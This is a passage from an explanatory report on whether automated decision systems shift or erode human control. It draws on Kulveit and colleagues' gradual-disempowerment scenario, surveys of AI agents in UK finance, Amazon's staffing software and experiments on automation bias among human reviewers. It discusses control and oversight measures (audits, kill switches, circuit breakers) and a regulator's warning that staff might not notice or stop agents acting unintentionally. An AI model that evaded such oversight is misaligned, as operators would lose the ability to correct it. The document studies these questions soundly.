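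Kulveit and colleagues infer that if AI does the work instead, people's influence as workers and consumers weakens. Strikers lose their leverage, and consumers without wages have little to spend. One institution also can't easily make up for the failure of another. For example, if a state shares out the profits of automation, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. They conclude that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

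The same mechanism operates on a small scale in a bank branch. A colleague who found the result of the bank's rules absurd told an adviser to process the parents' mortgage by hand. A bank that needs hundreds of advisers to carry out its policy cannot easily adopt one that they all find indefensible, but a bank that uses software instead does not face this constraint.

Even so, evidence from today's automated decision systems can test only the early steps of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that people have so far delegated only a small share of economic choices to algorithms, for trading, logistics and product recommendation. They also accept that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others. Their prediction is about AI that can replace people in nearly all cognitive work. A study of credit scoring can show whether staff lose discretion over one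 task, but not what happens when they have no other task to move to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

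This is a fair criticism of the emphasis. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, but mainly to explain why it might fail: companies that profit from automation would spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion. Yet Jedlička's historical comparisons come from societies that still needed people as workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear, so past resistance is weaker evidence about the future. Jedlička's objection has more force for a bank or a warehouse in 2026, because companies still need staff and customers still have wages.

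### Control through limits, audits and liability

Narayanan and Kapoor describe approving every decision and trusting the machine completely as two extremes, and list many methods in between, several of them from older branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before its launch and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker, in this sense a preset rule, automatically pauses activity that crosses a limit. Engineers can also restrict a system to the data and tools its task requires, and make its actions reversible.

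They argue from this that control can survive automation. Companies will want these methods because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense, and regulators can force reluctant companies to adopt them. People will spend more of their working time specifying what machines should do and supervising them. Factory work has already changed in this way, from making things by hand to programming production lines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns.

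Stock ordering fits this description well, because a retailer could control it without having a buyer approve every order. The retailer could cap each order at some multiple of recent sales, have someone examine a sample every month, and give staff a few hours to cancel an order before the supplier ships it.

Some items on the list, however, give less control than others. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects or remedies them or creates incentives to prevent future ones. The cap on orders is control in this sense. An audit prevents failures only if someone acts on its findings. A German bank's auditor might find a flaw in the Schufa score, for example, but the bank cannot rewrite the score.

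Monitoring also brings back the problem of fading skills. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to intervene only when a situation requires it, so they will rarely have practised. Alarms can help with attention, and Bainbridge recommended them, but she also asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working.

Control can move away from a person who still gets blamed when something goes wrong, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Narayanan told Fortune that this outcome is "not inevitable" because designers have many choices. He is right that a company can avoid it, but a company that gains a scapegoat has little reason to do so unless a court or regulator looks beyond the person recorded as responsible.

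Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with what came before. Narayanan (2026) himself says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless or until there is a discontinuity. The dispute matters little for a relay or a fixed lending rule, but it matters more if companies hand whole purchasing or lending departments to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human input.

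### A tool more reliable than its owner

Delegation may even increase control. If control means getting the result one wants, people gain control by using a tool that delivers that result more often, as the grid dispatcher did with automatic generation control. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, applies similar reasoning to company directors. Suppose a firm's tax software updates itself whenever the tax code changes. As long as human specialists can catch the software's mistakes, the directors may have a duty to have the specialists check its work. Once the software outperforms the specialists, the directors need only confirm that it still does.

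Fagan describes this as an erosion of oversight and thinks it will probably happen eventually. People could still be in charge of the company, since Delaware, for example, requires every corporate director to be human. Those directors would still choose the software and could replace it.

The calculator is an unusually favourable comparison, though, because anyone can check whether a sum is right. A bank can't check in the same way whether it was right to refuse an applicant, so its software could turn away sound applicants for years and still look excellent on the bank's own figures. And if the specialists leave once the software surpasses them, the directors lose the people they were supposed to compare it with.

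Some human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, take a position between the view that control is lost and the view that it is moved. They think the danger is greatest when a system works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes errors that matter. People watch a poor system closely because they expect it to fail, and a nearly perfect one hardly needs watching. These researchers also think that experts are about as vulnerable as novices and that training helps little.

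A simple calculation shows what this claim requires:

errors that get through = decisions × error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

The following figures are invented, for 1,000 loan decisions:

| System | Errors made | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Good | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Nearly perfect | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The good system lets through more errors than the poor one only because the share of errors the reviewer missed grew eightfold while the number of errors fell by just over two-thirds. If the reviewer's attention had declined more slowly, the better system would have been safer at every stage. Only experiments on real reviewers can show how fast attention declines. The 24 errors might still be fewer than the reviewer would make working alone.

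One remedy is to wait until a system clearly outperforms people before using it for high-stakes decisions. Another is to divide the job so that software handles the parts it does almost perfectly and people do the rest. At a border, for example, electronic gates can check passports while officers deal with customs and search for drugs. If the gates are only fairly reliable, somebody has to watch them and the original problem returns. A company can also use a plainly imperfect tool that draws on information its staff lack, provided they keep making their own judgements. They may stop doing so as the tool slowly improves.

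"Better than people" usually means better on average. A lending system could meet that standard and still refuse almost every applicant who has received a severance payment, so somebody has to choose whose errors to count before deciding that the system is good enough to run unsupervised.

### Observations that would separate loss from relocation

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people. People may keep effective rights to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Four practical questions help establish whether they have kept these.

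| Question | Counts for loss | Counts for relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the objective? | Nobody can, or nobody knows what the system is optimising | A particular manager, supplier or regulator can change it, and the decisions then change |
| Who can stop the system? | Nobody can in time, or stopping it would do too much damage | A person or a preset rule has stopped it without serious harm |
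| Who notices errors? | Outsiders discover them by chance, after much harm | Audits, alarms or complaints find them regularly, and somebody corrects the cause |
| Who can work without it? | Skilled staff have left and nobody rehearses | Staff practise doing the work, or the company can switch to another system |

What people do matters more here than what their job descriptions allow. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override the algorithm, but some managers forbade them to do so. Similarly, a kill switch, which lets a person halt or limit a system, is poor evidence of control if using it would black out a city.

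Override rates are hard to interpret. If reviewers change only one decision in a thousand, they may be rubber-stamping the rest, or the system may be right nearly every time. An investigator can tell which only by looking at cases where the system was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These measures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take back control.

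The claim that control has eroded also assumes that people once had it. If a loan officer in 1990 rarely noticed wrongly refused applicants, a bank that misses them today has not lost an ability to catch them. Evidence about an automated system is therefore more informative when it comes with evidence about the people who did the work before.

An automated system can move some kinds of control and remove others. A bank may be able to change its lending rules in an afternoon but have nobody left who could assess a thousand applications by hand. Control over policy has moved to its managers, but the bank has lost the ability to work without the software. Control may also move to someone the affected person cannot reach, such as a supplier that keeps its scoring method secret.

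The question of who can work without the system is the one most easily answered too early. A company that automates a task this year still employs people who remember how to do it, and a test of its emergency plans may go well for that reason alone. Repeating the test after those people have retired gives better evidence of whether the company can work without the system.

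## Surveys and workplace records of who decides

Finance has the best figures because British regulators have surveyed financial firms on how much of their decision-making they have automated. Logistics has no comparable survey, but leaked Amazon documents show in unusual detail how warehouse managers responded when software took over part of their job.

### Two per cent of what?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British finance, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters of the firms already used AI. These firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions.

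Some uses were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions alone but a person is supposed to oversee critical or ambiguous ones. The report puts these at 24% "of those", which literally means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all uses. It may mean 24% of all uses, though, and the chart's caption refers to a percentage of firms. So probably between 13% and 24% of AI uses worked roughly like the German banks' traffic light.

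These percentages are shares of uses, and one use can involve any number of decisions. A filter that screens every card payment counts as one use, as does a tool that a few lawyers use once a week. If the fully autonomous 2% included a single busy payment filter, that filter could easily make more decisions than most of the other systems together. Firms rated 62% of their uses as having low materiality, or little impact on the business, and 16% as having high materiality.

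The survey may also miss older automation. It defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, so a lender that uses fixed rules to reject applicants could reasonably omit those rules from its answer.

The regulators ran a fourth survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), this time asking about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions, and 80% of those had agents. Only 2%, about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

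The two figures of 2% can't show whether anything changed, because one is a share of AI uses and the other is a share of firms.

The more informative figure is the 46% of firms with agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. A relay acts within predefined rules too, and so would stock-ordering software with a cap on each order. Nobody has to approve such a system's individual actions, so people control it mainly through the rules. Some firms (22%) had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. These categories overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent.

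Firms were more careful with money and customers. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. A firm with this rule can still use older programs to decide when to place each part of an order, so people don't necessarily make every trading decision.

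### What the 52% measures

In June 2026 Reuters reported that 52% of financial firms in a Cambridge survey were actively adopting AI agents. The article also reported a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, that staff might not quickly notice or stop an agent that was not acting as intended. That warning makes the 52% look like the share of firms that have handed decisions to agents.

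*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) records how far 352 financial firms said they had got with several kinds of AI. Its 52% figure for agents combines the 29% of firms that were piloting them with the 23% that had reached the two later stages, "scaling" and "transforming". The figure measures adoption, so a bank trying out one agent that drafts computer code would count as much as a lender whose agents chase late payments all day. The Centre also cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. Between a fifth and a quarter is therefore a better estimate of the share of firms in such surveys that had agents in regular use.

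Most of the AI in these firms supports internal work. Process automation was the most common use, with 79% of firms having at least piloted it, followed by data visualisation and software engineering at 75% each. Credit risk modelling, which comes much closer to deciding who gets a loan, was at 54%.

The sample probably inflates the figure for agents. Firms volunteered to take part, 37% of them had fewer than 50 employees, and young financial technology companies (fintechs) outnumbered traditional institutions. Among fintechs, 57% were at least piloting agents, against 45% of traditional institutions. But the firms answered between October 2025 and January 2026, and many have presumably added agents since.

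A third survey found autonomous agents at a much larger share of firms than the British one did, though the difference may be mostly a matter of definition. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found agents at 62% of financial firms, and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms it surveyed, compared with 2% in the British survey. If agents that act within predefined rules, or need approval only for certain actions, also count as autonomous, the British figure rises to between 46% and 70%, depending on how much the categories overlap.

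| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | AI uses | 2% fully autonomous |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026, as reported by DIGIT | Firms | 2% have broadly autonomous agents; 46% have agents acting within set rules |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | Firms | 52% are at least piloting agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, as reported by CIO Dive | Firms that have deployed agents | 93% give them autonomy |

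Respondents to these surveys also have different reasons to slant their answers. The Cambridge Centre warns that its respondents were often likely to be the people who had championed AI inside their firms, which gave them a motive to report success. A firm answering its own regulator has more reason to stress how closely it supervises its software. The British survey was also voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

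### Many accountable people, less understanding

The surveys are more useful on who is accountable for these systems. Of the British firms using AI in 2024, 84% had at least one person accountable for their overall approach to it. For particular uses, most firms listed three or more responsible people or bodies. Executives were named by 72% of firms, developers and data scientists by 64%, and the staff who used the system by 57%.

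Yet only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used or planned to use, while 46% said they understood it partially, largely because other companies had built the models. If only the supplier understands a model, the executive responsible for it doesn't meet the tracing condition, even if the firm's records clearly name that executive.

Suppliers have since become more important. In the 2026 survey they provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most material, up from 35% two years earlier, although part of the rise may come from a different mix of firms. 凤凰网财经 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. German banks are in a similar position with the Schufa score. Of the British firms, 94% had a company-wide policy on AI, but only about half reported monitoring their systems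 continuously or reviewing them periodically. Without such checks, a bank that has a policy could still fail to notice that its software had started refusing the wrong people.

Firms and regulators also disagree about who should be responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution, but only 18% of the institutions and 16% of AI suppliers did. The institutions most often preferred to decide case by case. Control in these firms may well have moved from the operator to someone else, but regulators, institutions and suppliers do not agree on who that is.

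Sixty percent of traditional institutions were concerned about what the Centre calls loss of human oversight and collective forgetting, compared with 42% of regulators. Bainbridge's fear of fading skills is apparently more common inside banks than among their regulators.

### Advisers who handle special cases

A survey can record that a bank sends ambiguous loan applications to a person, but not what the person then does. To study what affects human control in practice, Züger and colleagues combined their interviews with legal analysis and a method computer scientists use to map how a system's parts fit together. They propose adding the handling of special cases to earlier researchers' list of roles that a human in the loop can play, and broadening the list's "resilience" role, in which a person keeps things working when the system fails.

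Applicants with unusual circumstances, such as the man with the severance payment, depend on an adviser who questions the system's answer. Two banks could therefore give a regulator identical answers but treat such applicants quite differently. Both might run the same software and send the same yellow cases to an analyst, while only one has advisers with the time and confidence to question a red light. Someone who applies online may never meet an adviser. The interviews show that bank staff sometimes question the system's answer, but bankers are more likely to remember the applicants they helped than the ones they didn't notice.

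### Amazon tells its managers to leave the software alone

Over more than a decade, Amazon has shifted decisions about how many people should work at each warehouse station from managers to software. Managers used to decide with spreadsheets and instinct, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021. From about 2014, Amazon flew spreadsheet experts from its warehouses to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. An early version recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

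In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of BFI4, Amazon's flagship warehouse near Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow, software that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. The managers could override it if they saw something going wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, remembered the early message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He thought his staff would have done better than the software and found the instruction hard to accept.

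Amazon knowingly accepted worse decisions for a while to improve AutoFlow. At first the program overreacted to small changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and back again a couple of hours later, but it improved. Amazon also replaced the troubleshooter in each warehouse with staff in Tempe, Arizona, who could watch several warehouses at once. This moved some control over staffing to another state. But the people who could do the job without AutoFlow had not yet left, and by 2021 Shobe was running the whole warehouse.

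### DOPLERS and the managers who switched it off

Two Business Insider stories, based on internal documents and messages, described newer programs that Amazon was testing by 2026. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, and Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. A third program automatically records when support staff check in, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the second story.

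Full Facility Load Balancing rechecks staffing about every three minutes, five times as often as AutoFlow did, so a manager has at most about three minutes to consider a recommendation before the next one arrives. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that the documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 per hour, so the expected benefit seems to be almost entirely saved wages.

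Many of the managers in the messages ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls, or found ways around them. Amazon's documents mention warehouses that kept too many staff and edited time records to hide the extra hours.

The managers explained that the software recommended cutting staff when the flow of packages dipped briefly, an overreaction like AutoFlow's in 2019. It also took people away from urgent work and sometimes prevented managers from giving idle workers something to do. One manager said it left packages circling the building when they should have gone through the first time. Another asked whether it allowed for a very large, strong worker clearing a backlog far faster than a 67-year-old less than five feet tall. That manager may have been right about those two workers, but the same remark could come from prejudice about age and size.

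Not every override corrected a mistake. Some managers wanted extra people to protect their own area's output, even if another area needed them more. The software may track the company's reasons, such as its total wage bill, but not those of a shift manager who will have to explain a backlog.

Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations were not enough. They argued in one document that manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced limits. They made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026 and set a target of fewer manual interventions in staffing, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026).

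Another document claimed that Amazon couldn't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This has some merit, because if the software recommends six people and the manager keeps ten, nobody finds out whether six would have been enough. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on some randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, which would test both the managers' judgement and the software's recommendations. The target for reducing overrides is harder to defend, because overrides will fall if managers can no longer make them, even if the recommendations don't improve.

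When an early test of enforcement went badly, a warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off at once and promised to explain later. A few minutes afterwards, an Amazon product manager agreed to disable it temporarily. People could evidently stop the system during the pilot, but the warehouse manager had to ask someone else to do it. Some managers wanted their warehouse's leaders to be able to switch it off themselves.

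If the software enforced its own staffing plan, the manager's role would change as well as shrink. At present a recommendation appears to need a manager's cooperation before anyone moves, which makes the manager a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. Under enforcement the manager would be at most a switch, and only if Amazon left some way to intervene.

Amazon told Business Insider that the story's central premise was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software gave them better information. It described one of the documents as an early plan and the projected savings as theoretical. It also said the messages came from a few managers giving feedback on a pilot, a point that BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* repeats.

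Amazon's reply and the leaked documents can both be accurate, since managers still made the decisions during the pilot and the planners wanted to change that. The documents are good evidence of what some people at Amazon intended in early 2026, but they don't show that the company has enforced anything in its ordinary warehouses. The assurance that managers make the final decision is also weaker than it sounds, because managers at BFI4 could override AutoFlow in 2019 but their executives told them to do so as little as possible.

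### No count from the control rooms

There seems to be no comparable public survey or set of leaked records from power grid or air traffic control rooms. Useful records would show how often grid dispatchers reject actions their software recommends, or how often air traffic controllers change the landing order their software proposes. Grid companies and air traffic services may well have logs that could supply these figures. Investigators reconstruct what people and machines did in major failures, sometimes second by second, but these reconstructions don't cover routine work.

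The banking surveys would be a poor model for a survey of control rooms. If the survey asked about systems that act within predefined rules, almost every relay on the grid would count, and few of those ever replaced a human decision. A better question would be who decides when to reroute power around an overloaded line, because software could plausibly take over that decision from control-room staff.

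## Laboratory and online experiments with human reviewers

Amazon's documents show managers overriding the staffing software, but not how often the managers were right. An experiment can measure this because the researchers plant the errors and know the correct answers. They can also give the software to only one of two groups to see what similar people do without it.

Many of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system when one's own check would have shown its error. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows a wrong output, as when a loan reviewer confirms a mistaken refusal. An error of omission is missing a problem the system did not flag, as when a grid controller overlooks an overloaded line because no alarm sounded.

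### Students with an imperfect monitor

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment from the late 1990s in which 80 students did tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor, which announced each event and told them how to respond.

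Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so a glance would have exposed every error. These are the average numbers of correct responses (the totals imply the figure of 6.0):

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
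| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Those with the monitor also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the monitor helped overall. With it, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. But if each mistake the monitor caused had done twice as much damage as a mistake on a routine event, the students would have been better off without it.

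On average, the students thought the monitor announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling afterwards, so it may not have caused the errors.

Later experiments suggest three ways people come to follow a wrong output. They may check only part of the available information, notice a contradiction but discount it, or look at the contradiction without taking it in. In the last case, they can sincerely report having checked. Similarly, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in 1998 that pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits were likely, when explaining their decisions, to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

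### Controllers whose conflict detector fails

Students are novices, so experienced staff might do better. In simulations published in 2005, fully qualified air traffic controllers used software that warned them when two aircraft were on conflicting paths. The software improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it. Their experience therefore did not fully protect them from the effects of inaccurate software, although a single conflict is thin evidence.

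A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments of this sort, each comparing different degrees of automation. It measured the correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51). It also went with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34), much as Bainbridge had predicted.

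The trade-off was sharpest where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments where this happened, the figures were +0.68 and −0.90, although the −0.90 seems to come from only two of them. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of what is going on. The German banks' traffic light counts as choosing an action because it shows front-desk staff what to do, whereas a screen that only summarised the applicant's income and debts would not. But most of the participants were students taking over a task that changed from moment to moment, which is much more like control-room work than loan-desk work. The meta-analysis also recorded no clear effect in either direction for the controllers tested in 2005.

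Two recent experiments with simulated air traffic control partly confirm and partly correct this pattern. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that participants with less automation were quicker to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed.

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 participants different combinations of two tools. One highlighted aircraft that might come too close, leaving the participant to separate them, and the other separated them automatically. Each participant experienced a single failure. When only the separating tool failed, people who also had working highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights and were 8 percentage points less likely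 to miss it.

When the highlights also failed, however, the share of participants who missed the problem was 15 percentage points higher than among people who had never had highlights. Among participants who had only highlights, it was 42 percentage points higher. A tool that only directs attention can therefore be more dangerous than one that does the whole job, if people stop looking at what it leaves unmarked. This suggests that banks should worry at least as much about the applications their software does not send to an analyst as about those it does.

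### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who work with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents an AI system from discriminating. Their experiment was much closer to a loan officer's work.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes, to simulate doing a job, and played a game that simulated repaying a loan. In the game, each person received 100 units of an experimental currency, worth €4.30. The sum then grew to 300, and they decided how much to send back to the lender. On average they returned 108.

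The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals from the two countries chose one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair AI, and a third saw grades from a generic one. The bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had paid back, and the HR staff earned money for every correct addition by one of the people they hired.

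The screen displayed a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade, so participants with the generic AI could see it discriminate by adding marks for men and deducting them for women. The researchers also told these participants that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told participants with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

None of this made participants more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants with an AI earned no more than those without one, though most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

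Yet the advice changed which applicants participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women over men, after allowing for the applicants' other characteristics. This gap disappeared with the fair AI and reversed in favour of men with the generic AI. Participants who decided alone also favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce this bias.

Participants had said beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups. The fair AI therefore did not suppress people's prejudices. It also did not help them discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had thought possible.

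### Whether the professionals ignored the advice

An early summary of the project, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their discriminatory preferences. This is accurate about how seldom they followed the advice but misleading about its effect. The gender bias in the professionals' decisions differed depending on which AI they used, and when Gaudeul and colleagues held applicants' characteristics constant, a better grade from the AI still raised an applicant's chance of selection. A later summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), drops the claim that overseers ignored the advice and reports that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair.

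Advice that rarely decides an individual case can still have a large effect across a whole bank because it pushes all staff in the same direction. An Italian banker's preference for Italians and a German banker's preference for Germans partly cancel out, whereas a system that favours men pushes all staff towards favouring men.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement and the lost earnings support this conclusion. But the reversal of the gender bias is hard to explain unless the generic AI also influenced some participants. The same group can apparently trust a system too little to benefit from its accuracy and still adopt some of its bias.

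Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews and group sessions. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. This matters because Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition for effective oversight is that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. A reviewer may want to prevent bad loans without being particularly motivated to prevent the bank from treating applicants unfairly.

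The interviewees also believed that they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and personal qualities, and they doubted that software could grade an interview. The experiment gave them little chance to show this, because each profile contained only six characteristics, all of which the generic AI had already used, and nobody could add a detail such as a severance payment. The results are therefore good evidence that reviewers do not remove a bias by looking again at the same data, but much weaker evidence about an adviser who can phone the applicant.

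Finally, the interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, letting them record their reasons for overriding, and monitoring the joint decisions of people and software for bias. The proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

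### Members of the public predicting defaults

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), had already tested one form of feedback. They recruited 732 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each to estimate the risk of default on 40 real loans from the company Lending Club. They paid for accuracy, using this formula:

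score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if they defaulted. Participants could expect to earn most by giving their honest estimate.

Some participants worked alone. The rest also saw a prediction from a statistical model, which Green and Chen presented in five ways:

- as a plain number
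- as the answer already filled in, which participants could change
- after participants had made their own estimate, which they could then revise
- with a list of the features that had raised or lowered the risk
- as a plain number, followed by immediate news of whether the borrower had defaulted

Every version except the one with immediate news reliably made people more accurate than working alone. People who made their own estimate first did best.

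The failure of feedback is surprising, because participants learned the fate of each loan within seconds, which no bank could offer its staff. Feedback may have failed because a single outcome reveals very little. Most borrowers with a 30% risk of default will repay, so one repayment does not show that the estimate was wrong. Reviewers may learn more from a summary of several hundred past decisions than from hearing about each one.

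Greater accuracy did not mean that participants knew when to trust the model. Green and Chen measured its influence on each estimate as follows:

influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is the participant's estimate, *r* is the model's prediction and *b* is the average estimate of people who worked alone. If people alone say 20%, the model says 40% and the participant says 30%, the influence is 0.5. An ideal reviewer would give the model more influence where it performs better. Participants did not do this with any of the five versions, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the model's.

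The participants were not loan officers, which Green and Chen acknowledge. Lending Club had approved every loan in the sample, so the experiment cannot show whether people would approve an applicant whom software had wrongly refused. The paper's finding of racial bias in how people used the model's predictions comes from a parallel experiment on pretrial release, because the loan data did not record race.

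*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a 2020 talk on the pair's experiments, adds that seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk. Bank staff who are shown risk scores might therefore refuse more borderline applicants than before, even if the scores are accurate.

### Why adding a reviewer can lower accuracy

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on combinations of people and AI in a 2024 meta-analysis. In-Mind's evidence review *Human oversight of AI* cites it for the finding that human involvement tends to make an AI system's decisions less accurate overall. Where the AI is better than the people, the combination may slightly outperform people working alone, but it rarely outperforms the AI alone.

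In-Mind imagines an AI system that is right in 90% of cases and a doctor who is right in 80%. Applied to 1,000 loan decisions, and assuming that the software and the reviewer make their mistakes independently, those figures give:

| Who is right | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 720 |
| Only the software | 180 |
| Only the reviewer | 80 |
| Neither | 20 |

Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, a reviewer working alone gets 800 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 260 decisions, of which the reviewer is right on 80 and the software on 180. To improve on the software, the reviewer must correct more of its errors among the 80 than they introduce among the 180, which takes some ability to tell when the software is wrong. Green and Chen's participants lacked this ability. The task also gets harder as software improves. If the software is right 98%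 of the time, the reviewer can correct only 16 decisions and can spoil 196.

This is a strong argument against asking someone to repeat the software's work with the same information. It is weaker against a reviewer who knows something the software does not, because that knowledge helps to pick out the 80 cases. A reviewer who approved a few more bad loans in return for fewer unjust refusals would also look like a failure in the table, though a bank might welcome that trade-off.

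In-Mind also warns that a reviewer with no power to change the result can make applicants trust the process more without improving it. There is strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved, partly because they expect to be able to persuade a human or get an explanation.

### What explanations, training and accountability changed

Explanations did little to help human reviewers. Showing Green and Chen's participants the reasons for a prediction did not help them judge when to rely on it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see that a woman had lost marks for her gender, but the generic AI still shifted their choices against women.

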